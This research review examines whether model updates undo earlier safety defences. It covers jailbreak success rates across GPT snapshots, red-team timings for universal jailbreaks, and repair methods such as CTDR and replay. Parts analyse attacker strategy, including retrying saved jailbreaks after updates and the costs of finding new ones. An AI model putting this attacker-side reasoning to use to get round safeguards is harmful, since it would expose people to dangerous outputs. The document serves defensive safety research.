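Meng and colleagues found that unlearning held up well under later defences, with small regressions in only 9 of 48 cases. This seems consistent with the relearning research, because preference pairs about harmful requests and sentences about stereotypes have little in common with questions about fictional authors, in subject or in form, and so should revive little. CAT accounted for five of the nine regressions, perhaps because it changes the weights more than the other methods do, but even then the privacy score never exceeded 0.11.

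These facts also tend to fade under further training, which probably helped. On Llama 3 8B, NPO left a privacy score of 0.49, and each of the four later defences cut it to between 0.16 and 0.25, although none targeted privacy.

Low scores may also hide knowledge that remains in the model. Many of the unlearned models in Meng and colleagues' tables score almost exactly 0.03, which looks like the lowest value the test can give. A model with no trace of a fact and a model that would recover it after a little retraining could both score 0.03. To tell them apart, a tester could retrain the model on half of the authors it was meant to forget and ask about the other half.

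### Which explanations predict that order matters

Counteraction alone gives no reason to expect the order of two defences to affect the finished model. If one defence always moved the activations by a and the other by b, the result would be h0 + a + b in either order, and RDC would have the same sign both ways. The layer-by-layer cosine in the first version of *Defenses at Odds* is also the same in both orders, because it compares models that have each had only one defence. Meng and colleagues had to explain the effect of order by changes in which layers the two defences shared. The shared layers were 6 and 7 when DPO came first, and 5 and 6 when RMU came first.

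The effect of a defence probably depends on the model it starts from, so the order of defences can matter. CAT trains against the current model's weaknesses, so it can repair refusals that an earlier fairness fix has damaged. Task-vector editing has no step that checks refusals. This would fit the large difference between the two orders on Qwen2.5 7B.

Shallow alignment and spurious forgetting lead to a more definite prediction that if later training tends to override earlier training, the most recent defence should be the strongest, so a model should usually be safer when safety training comes last. The published scores don't support this as a general rule, since the attack success rate was more often lower when the safety defence came first. For privacy, the results were almost evenly split. The score was better in 19 cases when unlearning came first and in 18 when it came last, and it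 was the same in 11.

The relearning account also predicts that training order matters, but only for data that resembles the forgotten material. Such data can revive the material only if the model trains on it after the unlearning. Privacy results were similar in either order, which fits this account, since none of the safety or fairness data concerned the fictional authors.

One large effect of order fits none of these accounts, which describe how later training weakens an earlier defence. On Qwen2.5 7B, NPO lowered the privacy score from 0.84 to 0.03 when it came first, but only from 0.817 to 0.815 when it followed DPO. RMU also achieved almost nothing after DPO. The earlier defence seems to have blocked the later one, possibly because DPO made the model resistant to unlearning. But the attack success rate also barely moved in these two runs, so the unlearning may have changed the model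 very little, perhaps because of a fault in the training. Repeating the runs would help show which explanation is right.

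## Have deployed models become easier to attack after an update?

In published tests, most new versions of commercial models have been harder to attack than the versions before them, but a few have been easier. The best-documented decline is in GPT-3.5, whose November 2023 snapshot resisted jailbreaks better than both the June 2023 and January 2024 snapshots. Unlike the controlled experiments on small open models, these tests cover products that people used, but the testers saw only the answers and had to guess what the provider had changed.

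### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, put harmful questions to ten snapshots of OpenAI's models. They first released the study in 2023 and later extended it, so it also covers models from 2024. They asked the questions plainly and then used three automated attacks:

- A template attack makes random changes to jailbreak prompts that people have written.
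- In a rewriting attack, a second language model revises the prompt after seeing the target's answer.
- A branching attack is a more elaborate version that explores several revisions and drops the unpromising ones.

GPT-4 judged the answers. Liu and colleagues report the share of questions that each snapshot refused, which the table converts into attack success rates.

| Snapshot | Plain question | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Branching attack |
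|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 29% | 86% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% | 44% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 2.5% | 75% | 77% | 71% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46% | 79% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9% | 66% | 45% | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 15% | 46% | 32% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 31% | 86% | 37% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 46% | 78% | 89% | 79% |
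| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 32% | 54% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 28% | 45% | 78% | 65% |

GPT-3.5 became more resistant to all three attacks in November 2023 and less resistant to all three in January 2024. With the June snapshot as M0, the November one as M1 and the January one as M2, the RRR is 0.75 for the template attack, 1.17 for the rewriting attack and 1.00 for the branching attack. The January snapshot had therefore lost most or all of the protection gained in November. This is probably the closest published match, in a commercial model, to a provider suppressing a behaviour that later returned.

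The evidence is strongest for the template attack. The study appears to use 160 questions. If so, GPT-3.5 refused 90 template prompts in November and 40 in January, a far larger drop than chance could explain. For the branching attack, refusals fell from 62 to 46, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17. Liu and colleagues ran each test three times with similar results, but repeating the same questions doesn't show that other questions would give similar results.

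For plain questions the RRR is only 0.09, so someone who asked the old questions again in January would have noticed almost no loss of protection, while someone using the template attack gained 31 percentage points. A persistent attacker therefore seems to have gained much more from the regression in GPT-3.5 than a casual one. The experiments on open models couldn't have shown this difference because they used fixed prompts.

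These attacks use the target's answers to improve their prompts, so each snapshot probably faced somewhat different prompts. The results therefore apply to an attacker who adapts to each version, and are weaker evidence about a user who saves prompts and tries them again after an update.

In the journal version of *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) call a major version change an "upgrade" and a smaller change within a version an "update". They class the January 2024 snapshot as an upgrade. But for users, all three snapshots are the same product, gpt-3.5-turbo, so the sequence looks more like updates to one model than a replacement. The names don't show whether OpenAI trained each snapshot from the one before it.

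### Which snapshot each name pointed to

Two related studies are consistent with this result, though they seem to contradict it until we check which snapshots each compared. One, which ends in late 2023, found that GPT-3.5 became much harder to attack around then. The other found that GPT-3.5 became harder to attack in February 2024, just when it switched to the supposedly weaker January snapshot.

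In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested 55 of the prompts, drawn from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts, on 390 questions with five tries each. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 model snapshot, 67.1% on June's and 10.3% on November's. For 129 prompts from smaller groups, the rate fell from 61% on the June snapshot to 16% on November's.

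In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (also known as *JailbreakRadar*), Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a range of attacks on gpt-3.5-turbo every two weeks. That name is an alias, which OpenAI switched on 16 February 2024 from the June 2023 snapshot directly to the January 2024 one, so the study never tested the November 2023 snapshot.

| Study | GPT-3.5 snapshots compared | Prompts | Result |
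|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | March, June and November 2023 | Fixed prompts from the internet | Little change, then a steep fall in attack success |
| Chu and colleagues | June 2023 and January 2024 | Human-written and automated | Most attacks less successful in January |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 | Automated | Attacks less successful in November, then more successful in January |

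The studies also agree where they overlap. Chu and colleagues found that the switch in February mostly stopped human-written jailbreaks and attacks that disguise the text of a question, while the template, rewriting and branching attacks stayed fairly stable. In Liu's results, the template attack's success rate was 11 points lower in January 2024 than in June 2023, and the rates for the rewriting and branching attacks barely differed.

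A program that used the alias skipped the November snapshot, so its users went from June's weak protection to January's slightly better protection. Protection declined only for developers who had chosen the November snapshot by name and then moved to the January one. Whether an update is a regression can therefore depend on which version a user had before.

The three studies together also suggest that saved prompts did not start working again on the January snapshot, and that only attackers who adapted their prompts benefited from the January decline. Human-written jailbreaks worked well on the June snapshot but mostly failed on the November one and, in tests by Chu and colleagues, on the January one too. The evidence is limited because Chu and colleagues followed only three sets of human-written prompts and show the results over time only as a graph.

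The November protection depended partly on the wording of known prompts. When Shen and colleagues reworded prompts it had blocked, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of rewording. This helps explain why Liu's automated attacks still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time against the same snapshot.

All three studies come from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and share two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Their results for plain questions also differ. Shen and colleagues found that the June and November 2023 snapshots both gave harmful answers to about 41% of questions, while Liu and colleagues report a fall from 29% to zero. Chu and colleagues, who seem to have used the same questions and judging method as Liu, report 44% for GPT-3.5, which matches none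 of Liu's three snapshots. Liu's zero in particular deserves some caution.

### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4 and GPT-4o as gradually becoming more robust, but their scores show a second clear decline in robustness. The three later GPT-4 snapshots belong to GPT-4 Turbo, a different model from the original GPT-4, so a fair test of updates starts with the November 2023 snapshot. All three attacks became less successful in January 2024 and more successful again in April. The success rate of the template attack went from 66% to 46% and then to 86%, an RRR of 2.0, which left the April snapshot considerably weaker against this attack than the November one. The RRR was 0.36 for the rewriting attack and 0.73 for the branching attack.

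Harmful answers to plain questions also rose, from 9% to 15% and then to 31%. This rise may not have been a failure, because the questions cover everything that providers' policies restrict, including political campaigning and adult content. The eight models Chu tested answered, on average, 86% of plain questions about political activities but only 3% of those about illegal activities. If OpenAI had decided to let GPT-4 Turbo write more campaign material, the same test would count that as a decline in safety. Liu's rates combine all subjects, so they don't show whether the extra answers were dangerous or merely newly permitted.

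GPT-4o became harder to attack with each snapshot, although the rewriting attack's success rate hardly changed between the last two. Across the three families, there are seven changes from one version to the next, counting the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. All three attacks became less successful in five of these changes and more successful in the other two. In this small sample, a provider's update is more likely to help than to harm. The three attacks always changed in the same direction, which suggests that the two declines in safety reflect a general change in how readily the model or its filters refused. A gap in one specific defence would more likely have helped one attack and not the others.

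### Successive models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly compare one model with its successor. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. They left providers' content filters on because users encounter the models that way. The table gives three of these scores for four pairs of successive commercial models.

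| Step | Jailbreak robustness | Safety alignment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 51.4 to 90.2 | 97.5 to 95.6 | 91.1 to 69.4 |
| Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5 | 70.5 to 98.5 | 99.3 to 97.0 | 80.8 to 78.7 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 47.4 to 73.2 | 94.0 to 97.0 | 67.4 to 68.4 |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 | 73.2 to 78.1 | 97.0 to 88.0 | 68.4 to 68.2 |

Jailbreak robustness rose every time, in three cases by more than 25 points. Each of these three steps replaced one model with another, so they show that the companies' newer products resist jailbreaks better, but not that updates preserve earlier protections. Judging by its version number, Grok 4.1 is closer to an update, although companies follow no common rule for numbering versions. It was somewhat harder to jailbreak than Grok 4 but scored nine points lower on safety alignment, which covers a wide range of harmful and policy-violating prompts.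 Grok 4.1 may therefore have been more likely than Grok 4 to answer harmful requests that used no special technique.

An average score can also hide a weakness that has returned. In the jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points. A provider could strengthen a model against nine kinds of attack, weaken it against a tenth and still report a higher average score.

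Deniz and colleagues calculated seven changes in privacy score between successive model generations, and GPT-5's fall was the largest. Six of the seven scores fell, though Gemini's fell by only 0.2 points, and Grok's rose by one point. Their heading for this result, "Advancing model capability degrades privacy", is too strong. They attribute the declines to choices about training and data, and one comparison is between a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a much larger successor.

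The privacy scores may have little to do with recovering suppressed data. Two of the four tests check whether a model reproduces email addresses or details from court documents. The other two check whether it recognises private information and whether its judgements about privacy match people's. GPT-5 could have lost points on any of these. Even if it revealed more personal details than GPT-4o, nothing indicates that OpenAI had made GPT-4o unlearn them.

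Results for open models are mixed. In Liu's tests, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered none of the plain harmful questions, while its Llama 3 successor answered 9%. The newer model was more resistant to the template and rewriting attacks but less resistant to the branching attack. Again, one model replaced another, and people could keep using the old one.

Among the most recent models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 most resembles GPT-3.5, because it lost most of a recent gain in robustness. A red-team study found that decline, whereas OpenAI reported the fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's jailbreak resistance. A provider's report is stronger evidence of a decline than an outside test, because the provider can test the old and new models with the same filters or with none. An outside test is stronger evidence of what an attacker can exploit, because the provider may compensate for the decline,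 as OpenAI partly did.

Both kinds of evidence cover only models that a provider chose to release. If companies regularly hold back models that do worse in safety tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, tests of released versions will underestimate how often further training weakens a protection. But only the released versions matter to an attacker without inside access.

### Why outside tests can't identify the cause

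An outside tester measures the whole system at once. If a filter checks a model's answers, the rate of harmful answers that the tester sees is

visible rate = model's rate × share of harmful answers that the filter lets through

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts and a filter blocks half of them, so the visible rate is 10%. If the visible rate rises to 20% after an update, the model's own rate may have doubled to 40%, or the provider may have switched the filter off. A change to the system prompt can also alter the model's own rate, even if the weights stay the same. Testers can't tell which of these happened by measuring the visible rate once before the update and once after, however many prompts they send.

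Shen and colleagues tested the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 with jailbreak prompts that no longer worked, replacing the harmful question with a harmless one, such as a simple sum. The model still refused, evidently because the safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text around the question. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed defence. An outsider can't tell from this test where the defence is, because a filter that recognises jailbreak prompts would produce the same refusals as training the model to refuse anything that resembles one.

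If OpenAI had trained the defence into the weights, the January decline may have happened because later training weakened it, as in the experiments on open models. If the defence was a filter, OpenAI may have made the filter less strict, in which case the decline is not evidence of how well safety training survives further training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems made the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 worse at other tasks. They cite an OpenAI announcement about measures to keep "GPTs" within the company's usage policies. But the announcement introduces GPTs, the customised chatbots that people can build within ChatGPT, so it may not describe the snapshot.

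The November snapshot had problems with ordinary work. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, it scored 19%, compared with 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January one. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the model often failed to follow the response template, which Liu and colleagues confirmed from its outputs.

This points to another explanation for the January decline. OpenAI may have been trying to make the model follow instructions again, and because a jailbreak is a set of instructions, better obedience could have helped the attacks without any change to the safety training. If so, the decline, like the flattery in GPT-4o, would be a regression but not a defence conflict.

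Providers have a reason to relax strict safeguards. Among the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.39. The trade-off is avoidable, since Claude 4.5 resisted jailbreaks better than Claude 3.5 and refused fewer harmless prompts. But when a protection weakens after an update, the provider may have deliberately chosen to make the model refuse less.

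Frequent testing can at least show when a change happened. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary classification tasks weekly from January 2024 and found that accuracy on several of them shifted between 12 and 19 February. OpenAI's release notes confirmed that the alias had moved to a new snapshot on 16 February. The two-week jailbreak tests by Chu and colleagues showed a change on the same date. But moving an alias replaces one complete snapshot with another, so any difference between the two could have caused the change, even when the exact date is known.

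Chu and colleagues also saw small fluctuations after the switch and suspected further unannounced updates, but ordinary variation could explain the fluctuations. When they repeated attacks on GPT-3.5, the results usually varied by 1 to 5 percentage points, because the automated attacks also involve chance.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a change much further when they have the model's weights. Deniz and colleagues compared open models with versions that developers had trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Between versions with the same base, this training reduced the score for robustness against slightly altered text from 56.9 to 2.6. The same inputs also produced very different activations in the two versions. Another training method preserved the activations much better, which suggests that the choice of method mattered.

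The score comes from classification tasks that a model could get right fairly often by guessing, so 2.6 may mean that the retrained model stopped answering in the expected form, as the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 did. With open weights, other researchers can check this by rerunning the models and reading the answers.

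## What does a regression give an attacker who could look for a new jailbreak?

A regression can save an attacker the work of finding a new jailbreak, so its value depends on how hard that work is. It may add little for a determined attacker, who will probably succeed anyway, since expert testers keep finding ways past the safeguards of leading models. It is more useful to most people, who lack that expertise. A provider can rerun every attack it knows about before it releases an update, but this doesn't cover attacks it has never seen.

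### The effort needed for a new jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models by posing as an attacker and looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests to the same model. As of December 2025, it had found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

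AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. This is good evidence that some safeguards have improved. The expert reused a publicly known attack on the older system but had to develop a new one for the newer system. As a rough estimate, then, an update that made a known attack work again on a well-defended model could save an expert most of a working day. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

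This estimate is weak because it rests on only two tests, on two different systems, and Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's results, calls time "a pretty rough metric". He also reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A regression saves an attacker almost no time where a new jailbreak takes 10 minutes, and is most useful where the provider's other protections are strongest.

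Newer results concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, and AISI expected to find more. The testers could see the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker can't, so these times probably understate the effort an outsider would need.

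OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. These rates don't measure how long an expert would need to find an attack that the tests don't include.

### Experts and other attackers

For people who can only reuse published attacks, the cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely by model. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, running 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable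 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

FAR.AI's failure on GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's success, because AISI's testers had privileged access and, before releasing the model, OpenAI had worked to fix the attacks they reported. Together, the results suggest that experts can get past the best safeguards within hours, while people who depend on published techniques may not get past them at all. If an update reopened a published technique, it would give these less skilled attackers a jailbreak they previously lacked.

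Suppose an old attack has a 5% chance of working again after an update and takes 10 minutes to try, while a new attack takes an expert 7 hours to develop. An expert who tries the old attack first has a 5% chance of saving 7 hours, or 21 minutes on average. Subtracting the 10 minutes spent trying leaves 11 minutes, less than 3% of the work. For someone who can't develop a new attack, trying the old one raises the chance of success from zero to 5%.

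A regression helps someone with little skill only if they know the old attack and the weakened model doesn't block it. The January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 apparently still blocked saved prompts despite being weakened. FAR.AI points out that an attacker can also switch to a less protected model. A regression in a well-defended model therefore matters most if that model can do something harmful that the others can't.

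Besides taking time, a long search for a new jailbreak produces many failed attempts, which could get the attacker's account flagged. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that its monitoring systems flag as risky. Reusing an old attack may take only a few prompts, although a provider that knows the attack may recognise it.

The number of failures matters even more for tasks that need many harmful answers. OpenAI says that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of conversation turns. Meng and colleagues found that attacks on the larger Qwen model succeeded 0.58% of the time before a debiasing update and 28.7% of the time after it. If these rates applied to every step of a task that needs 50 harmful answers, an attacker would need about 8,600 prompts before the update and 174 after it. A provider would be much more likely to notice an attacker who sent 8,600 prompts.

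### Repeated updates

A provider that keeps a record of attacks can stop many of them from returning. OpenAI says it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks. Its best automatically discovered universal jailbreak succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after further fixes. The automated search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, while rerunning one known attack before the next release takes far less.

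The provider can't do this for attacks it doesn't know about. An attacker has good reason to keep an effective jailbreak private, and a general improvement in safety training may block it without the provider learning that it existed. The provider then has no test for that attack, while the attacker can retry the prompt after every update.

An attacker could gain by retrying after each update. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of reopening a given weakness, independently of the other updates, and the provider always closes it again at the next update. The weakness is then open only about 5% of the time, so an attacker who tries once would probably fail. But the chance that at least one of twelve updates reopens it is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so an attacker who tries after every update would succeed almost half the time.

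The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of all weaknesses never reopen and the other half reopen with probability 10% per update, the average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen weakness reopens within twelve updates falls from 46% to 36%. If an attacker has saved ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 5% chance of reopening per update, the chance that at least one reopens within twelve updates is 99.8%. The jailbreaks probably aren't independent, since the success rates of the three attacks on OpenAI's snapshots always rose or fell together. If all ten reopened at the same times, the chance would be 46%, the same as for a single jailbreak.

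The 5% is also invented. The experiments on open models and the tests of commercial snapshots measured changes in average attack success, which don't show how often a particular blocked attack starts working again.

### What regression does to round-by-round repair

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when repeated testing and repair will eventually protect a system. They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks. In each round, the defender has a probability of at least ε of discovering any attack that still works. The defender repairs the system against every attack it discovers, and those repairs last.

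Under these assumptions, an attack that works at the start survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over all the attacks gives

P(at least one attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

With N = 100 attacks and a chance ε = 20% of discovering each one per round, the chance that any still works after 50 rounds is at most 0.14%. The average number of rounds needed to repair everything is at most N/ε = 500, a much looser bound.

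The proof needs repairs to persist, and Majumdar and Chavan state this as an explicit assumption. They don't calculate what happens without it, but a simple extension shows how much depends on it. Let each repaired attack reopen with probability ρ per round, and let the chance of discovery be exactly ε. In the long run, attacks reopen as fast as the defender repairs them, and the share that works at any time settles at

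ρ / (ρ + ε)

If ρ is 5% and ε is still 20%, the share is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. On average, 20 of the 100 attacks work, however many rounds the defender completes. If the defender reruns old attacks and catches nine in ten reopenings before release, ρ falls to 0.5% and the average falls to between two and three attacks. This reduction depends on the defender knowing the attacks.

A regression breaks the assumption that repairs persist only if the attack had been repaired in the first place. For a system whose answers vary, Majumdar and Chavan count an attack as repaired if its chance of success is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the rise from 0.6% to 28.7% on the Qwen model would reopen a repaired weakness. The rise from 47% to 52% on the smallest Llama model would not, because the first defence never brought the success rate below 5%.

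Another of their results supports the view that regressions add little. When a provider lets a model accept longer inputs, attacks that were previously too long become possible. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can eventually repair each one and still have some unrepaired at every moment. An attacker who is good at finding new attacks may then never need an old one to work again.

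### Saved effort and deterrence

A regression that only saves an attacker effort still matters, because providers describe that effort as part of their defence. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. If a safeguard protects people mainly by requiring this effort, a regression that greatly reduces it removes much of the protection.

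The second part of the paper by Majumdar and Chavan offers a way to think about this. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a decision and the other responds. The defender first pays for a rate m of finding weaknesses before attackers do, and a rate μ of repairing them after an attack succeeds. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into searching. The attacker gives up if

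m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is the attacker's benefit for each unit of time that a weakness stays usable, r is the rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort. Majumdar and Chavan set v to 4 and r and c to 1 in their basic example, so a defender with m and μ both equal to 2 just deters the attacker.

The game doesn't include regressions, but we can represent one that makes a working attack easier to find as an increase in r. If r doubles, the right-hand side rises to 8, and the attacker starts searching because an attack is now worth attempting, even without any new ability. By the paper's formula, the attacker then finds the weakness before the defender 29% of the time. If r rises 40-fold, about the ratio between AISI's two times, the attacker finds it first 84% of the time.

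Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, and real attackers can't observe a provider's testing and repair rates so precisely, so we can't use the game to estimate how large the effect is in practice. It does show why the claim that determined experts always succeed can't settle the dispute, because that claim leaves out people who decide whether to attack based on how much effort it takes.

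### A measurement that could settle the dispute

A direct test would measure how much an old attack helps someone who could also look for a new one. Researchers could collect attacks that worked on an early version of a model and failed on a later one, then give them to half the testers. The other half would start from scratch. Both groups would try to jailbreak the next version, with the same time limit, filters and rules for suspending accounts. Some of the old attacks should be unknown to the provider, because it may already have retested the others.

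The researchers should recruit experts and novices, and compare the share of each group that succeeds within an hour, a day and a week. Average times would be misleading because many novices would never succeed. The researchers should also run the comparison on the model version in which the old attacks were blocked. Old attacks can give testers useful ideas even if none works unchanged, and this second comparison would separate that benefit from the effect of the regression.

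Testing one update wouldn't be enough, because regressions may be rare but very useful to an attacker when they happen. Majumdar and Chavan call for long-running studies of how often later updates reintroduce earlier failures. Such studies would supply the number missing from the 5% calculation. If old attacks rarely started working again, or only saved experts a few minutes and didn't help novices, regressions would be a minor part of the jailbreak problem. If novices regularly succeeded with attacks the provider had never seen, the provider would need to do more than rerun known attacks.

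## How can an update preserve earlier protections?

A provider can limit how much an update changes the model, repeat some of the earlier safety training during the update, or add the new fix without changing the weights. Repeating earlier training, known as replay, has the best evidence. The most effective version kept harmful answers rare through three updates in a row, but it made one model refuse most harmless requests that looked suspicious.

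Much of this evidence comes from updates that taught a model an ordinary task, such as mathematics. Only Meng and colleagues, and Arif and colleagues with their prefix patches, tried to preserve one defence while adding another.

### Penalising reversals inside the model

In every regression that Meng and colleagues examined for the revised *Defenses at Odds*, the later defence had pushed the model's activations back against the shift from the first defence. They therefore added a penalty for such reversals to the later defence's training, a method they call Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR).

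They first identify the layers that support the first defence and, in each of these layers, one direction associated with the risk it targets. They then take a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For each anchor, a is the distance that the first defence moved the activations along that direction, and b is the distance that the model has moved along it since. If a and b have opposite signs, the later training is undoing the first defence on that prompt. The penalty for one layer is

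penalty = Σ ( max(0, −a × b) )² / Σ a²

where both sums run over the anchors. The total loss is the later defence's own loss plus the penalties from all the chosen layers. Layers that contributed more to the first defence in a restoration test get more weight.

Suppose the first defence moved two anchors by 4 and 2, and the later defence moves them by −1 and +3. Only the first anchor has moved backwards, so the penalty is (4 × 1)² / (16 + 4) = 0.8. If it had moved back by 2 instead of 1, the penalty would be 3.2. Movement in the same direction as the first defence's, or at right angles to it, adds no penalty, so the later defence can still change the model a good deal.

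Meng and colleagues tested CTDR on six conflicts. The last column gives the share of the later defence's own risk reduction that remained.

| Model | First defence, then later defence | RRR without CTDR | RRR with CTDR | Later defence's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then RMU | 0.31 | −0.05 | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then NPO | 0.23 | −0.43 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, then NPO | 0.70 | 0.00 | 96.9% |
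| Gemma 7B | CAT, then NPO | 0.22 | −0.44 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NPO, then CAT | 0.05 | 0.00 | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unbias, then CAT | 0.53 | −0.08 | 100.9% |

With CTDR, the attack success rate on Gemma 2 2B stayed at about 41% after the unlearning instead of rising to 52%. On Llama with DPO and NPO, it was about 39% after the unlearning, compared with 47% before it and 51% after unlearning without CTDR.

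The negative values are a little puzzling, because CTDR only resists reversals and doesn't push the model to become safer than it was after the first defence. The extra safety could come from the unlearning itself once the penalty blocks its harmful side effect, or from chance, since each result comes from one training run. The model might also have started refusing more requests of every kind, which wouldn't show up in either RRR or the later defence's gain.

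The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. The later defence is RMU, NPO or CAT in all six cases, but four of the five largest rises in harmful answers followed a debiasing method. One of these, the rise from 1% to 29% on Qwen2.5 7B after task-vector editing, is the regression that would be worst if an attacker found it. Task-vector editing changes the weights directly and never minimises a loss on the model it is debiasing, so a provider couldn't add the CTDR penalty without redesigning the method.

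Meng and colleagues compare CTDR only with unprotected training. The later defences kept nearly all their gains, so CTDR probably didn't work just by weakening the update. But a comparison with replay, or with an equally strong penalty along a random direction, would show whether the chosen directions matter.

CTDR needs stored measurements from the model before and after the first defence, and extra computation during training. A provider with a dozen earlier fixes would need a set of anchors and directions for each, and the combined penalties might limit how much the next update can change the model. Meng and colleagues tested one later defence at a time, with fixed prompts, on models with up to about 7 billion weights. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

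### Freezing a layer

In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues proposed a blunter remedy. They found the layer where the two defences pushed the activations in the most conflicting directions, then kept its weights fixed during the later training. Finding that layer requires training an extra model with only the later defence.

Freezing one layer lowered the RRR in all three conflicts tested. The RRR fell from 1.02 to −0.15 for DPO followed by RMU on Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.11 to 0.16 for Unbias followed by RMU on Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only from 0.43 to 0.30 for Unbias followed by CAT on Gemma 2 2B. The later defence also worked slightly better with the layer frozen in all three cases.

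The impressive Qwen result is probably due largely to chance, because this regression almost disappeared in the revised paper without any freezing. If repeating the experiment can remove the regression, a single run with a frozen layer can't show that freezing removed it. The same problem affects the Llama result less severely, because some of that regression remained in the revision.

Freezing a layer's weights also doesn't keep its output constant, because its inputs change when earlier layers change. Later layers can also alter how the model uses that output. CTDR deals with this more directly by constraining the activations and letting the weights change.

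### Replay and related methods

Researchers in continual learning study how to train a model on successive tasks without making it forget the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues treated safety training as the first task and ordinary fine-tuning as the second, then compared six of the field's methods.

They trained each model on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, film-review sentiment or Python coding. The six methods were:

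- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for safety.
- **Learning without forgetting (LwF)** penalises changes in the last layer's activations on the new task's data, so it needs no stored safety examples.
- **A-GEM** checks whether a training step would raise the loss on stored safety examples, and if so removes the part of the step responsible.
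- **Dark experience replay (DER)** stores safety examples with the safety-trained model's raw scores for each possible next token, and trains the updated model to reproduce those scores.
- **Refresh learning** replays stored safety examples and adds a small unlearning step before each ordinary training step.
- **MagMax** combines the models after training. For each weight, it uses whichever task's change was larger.

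The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. It omits sentiment because even ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment produced an attack success rate of only 6%.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after coding | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
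| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
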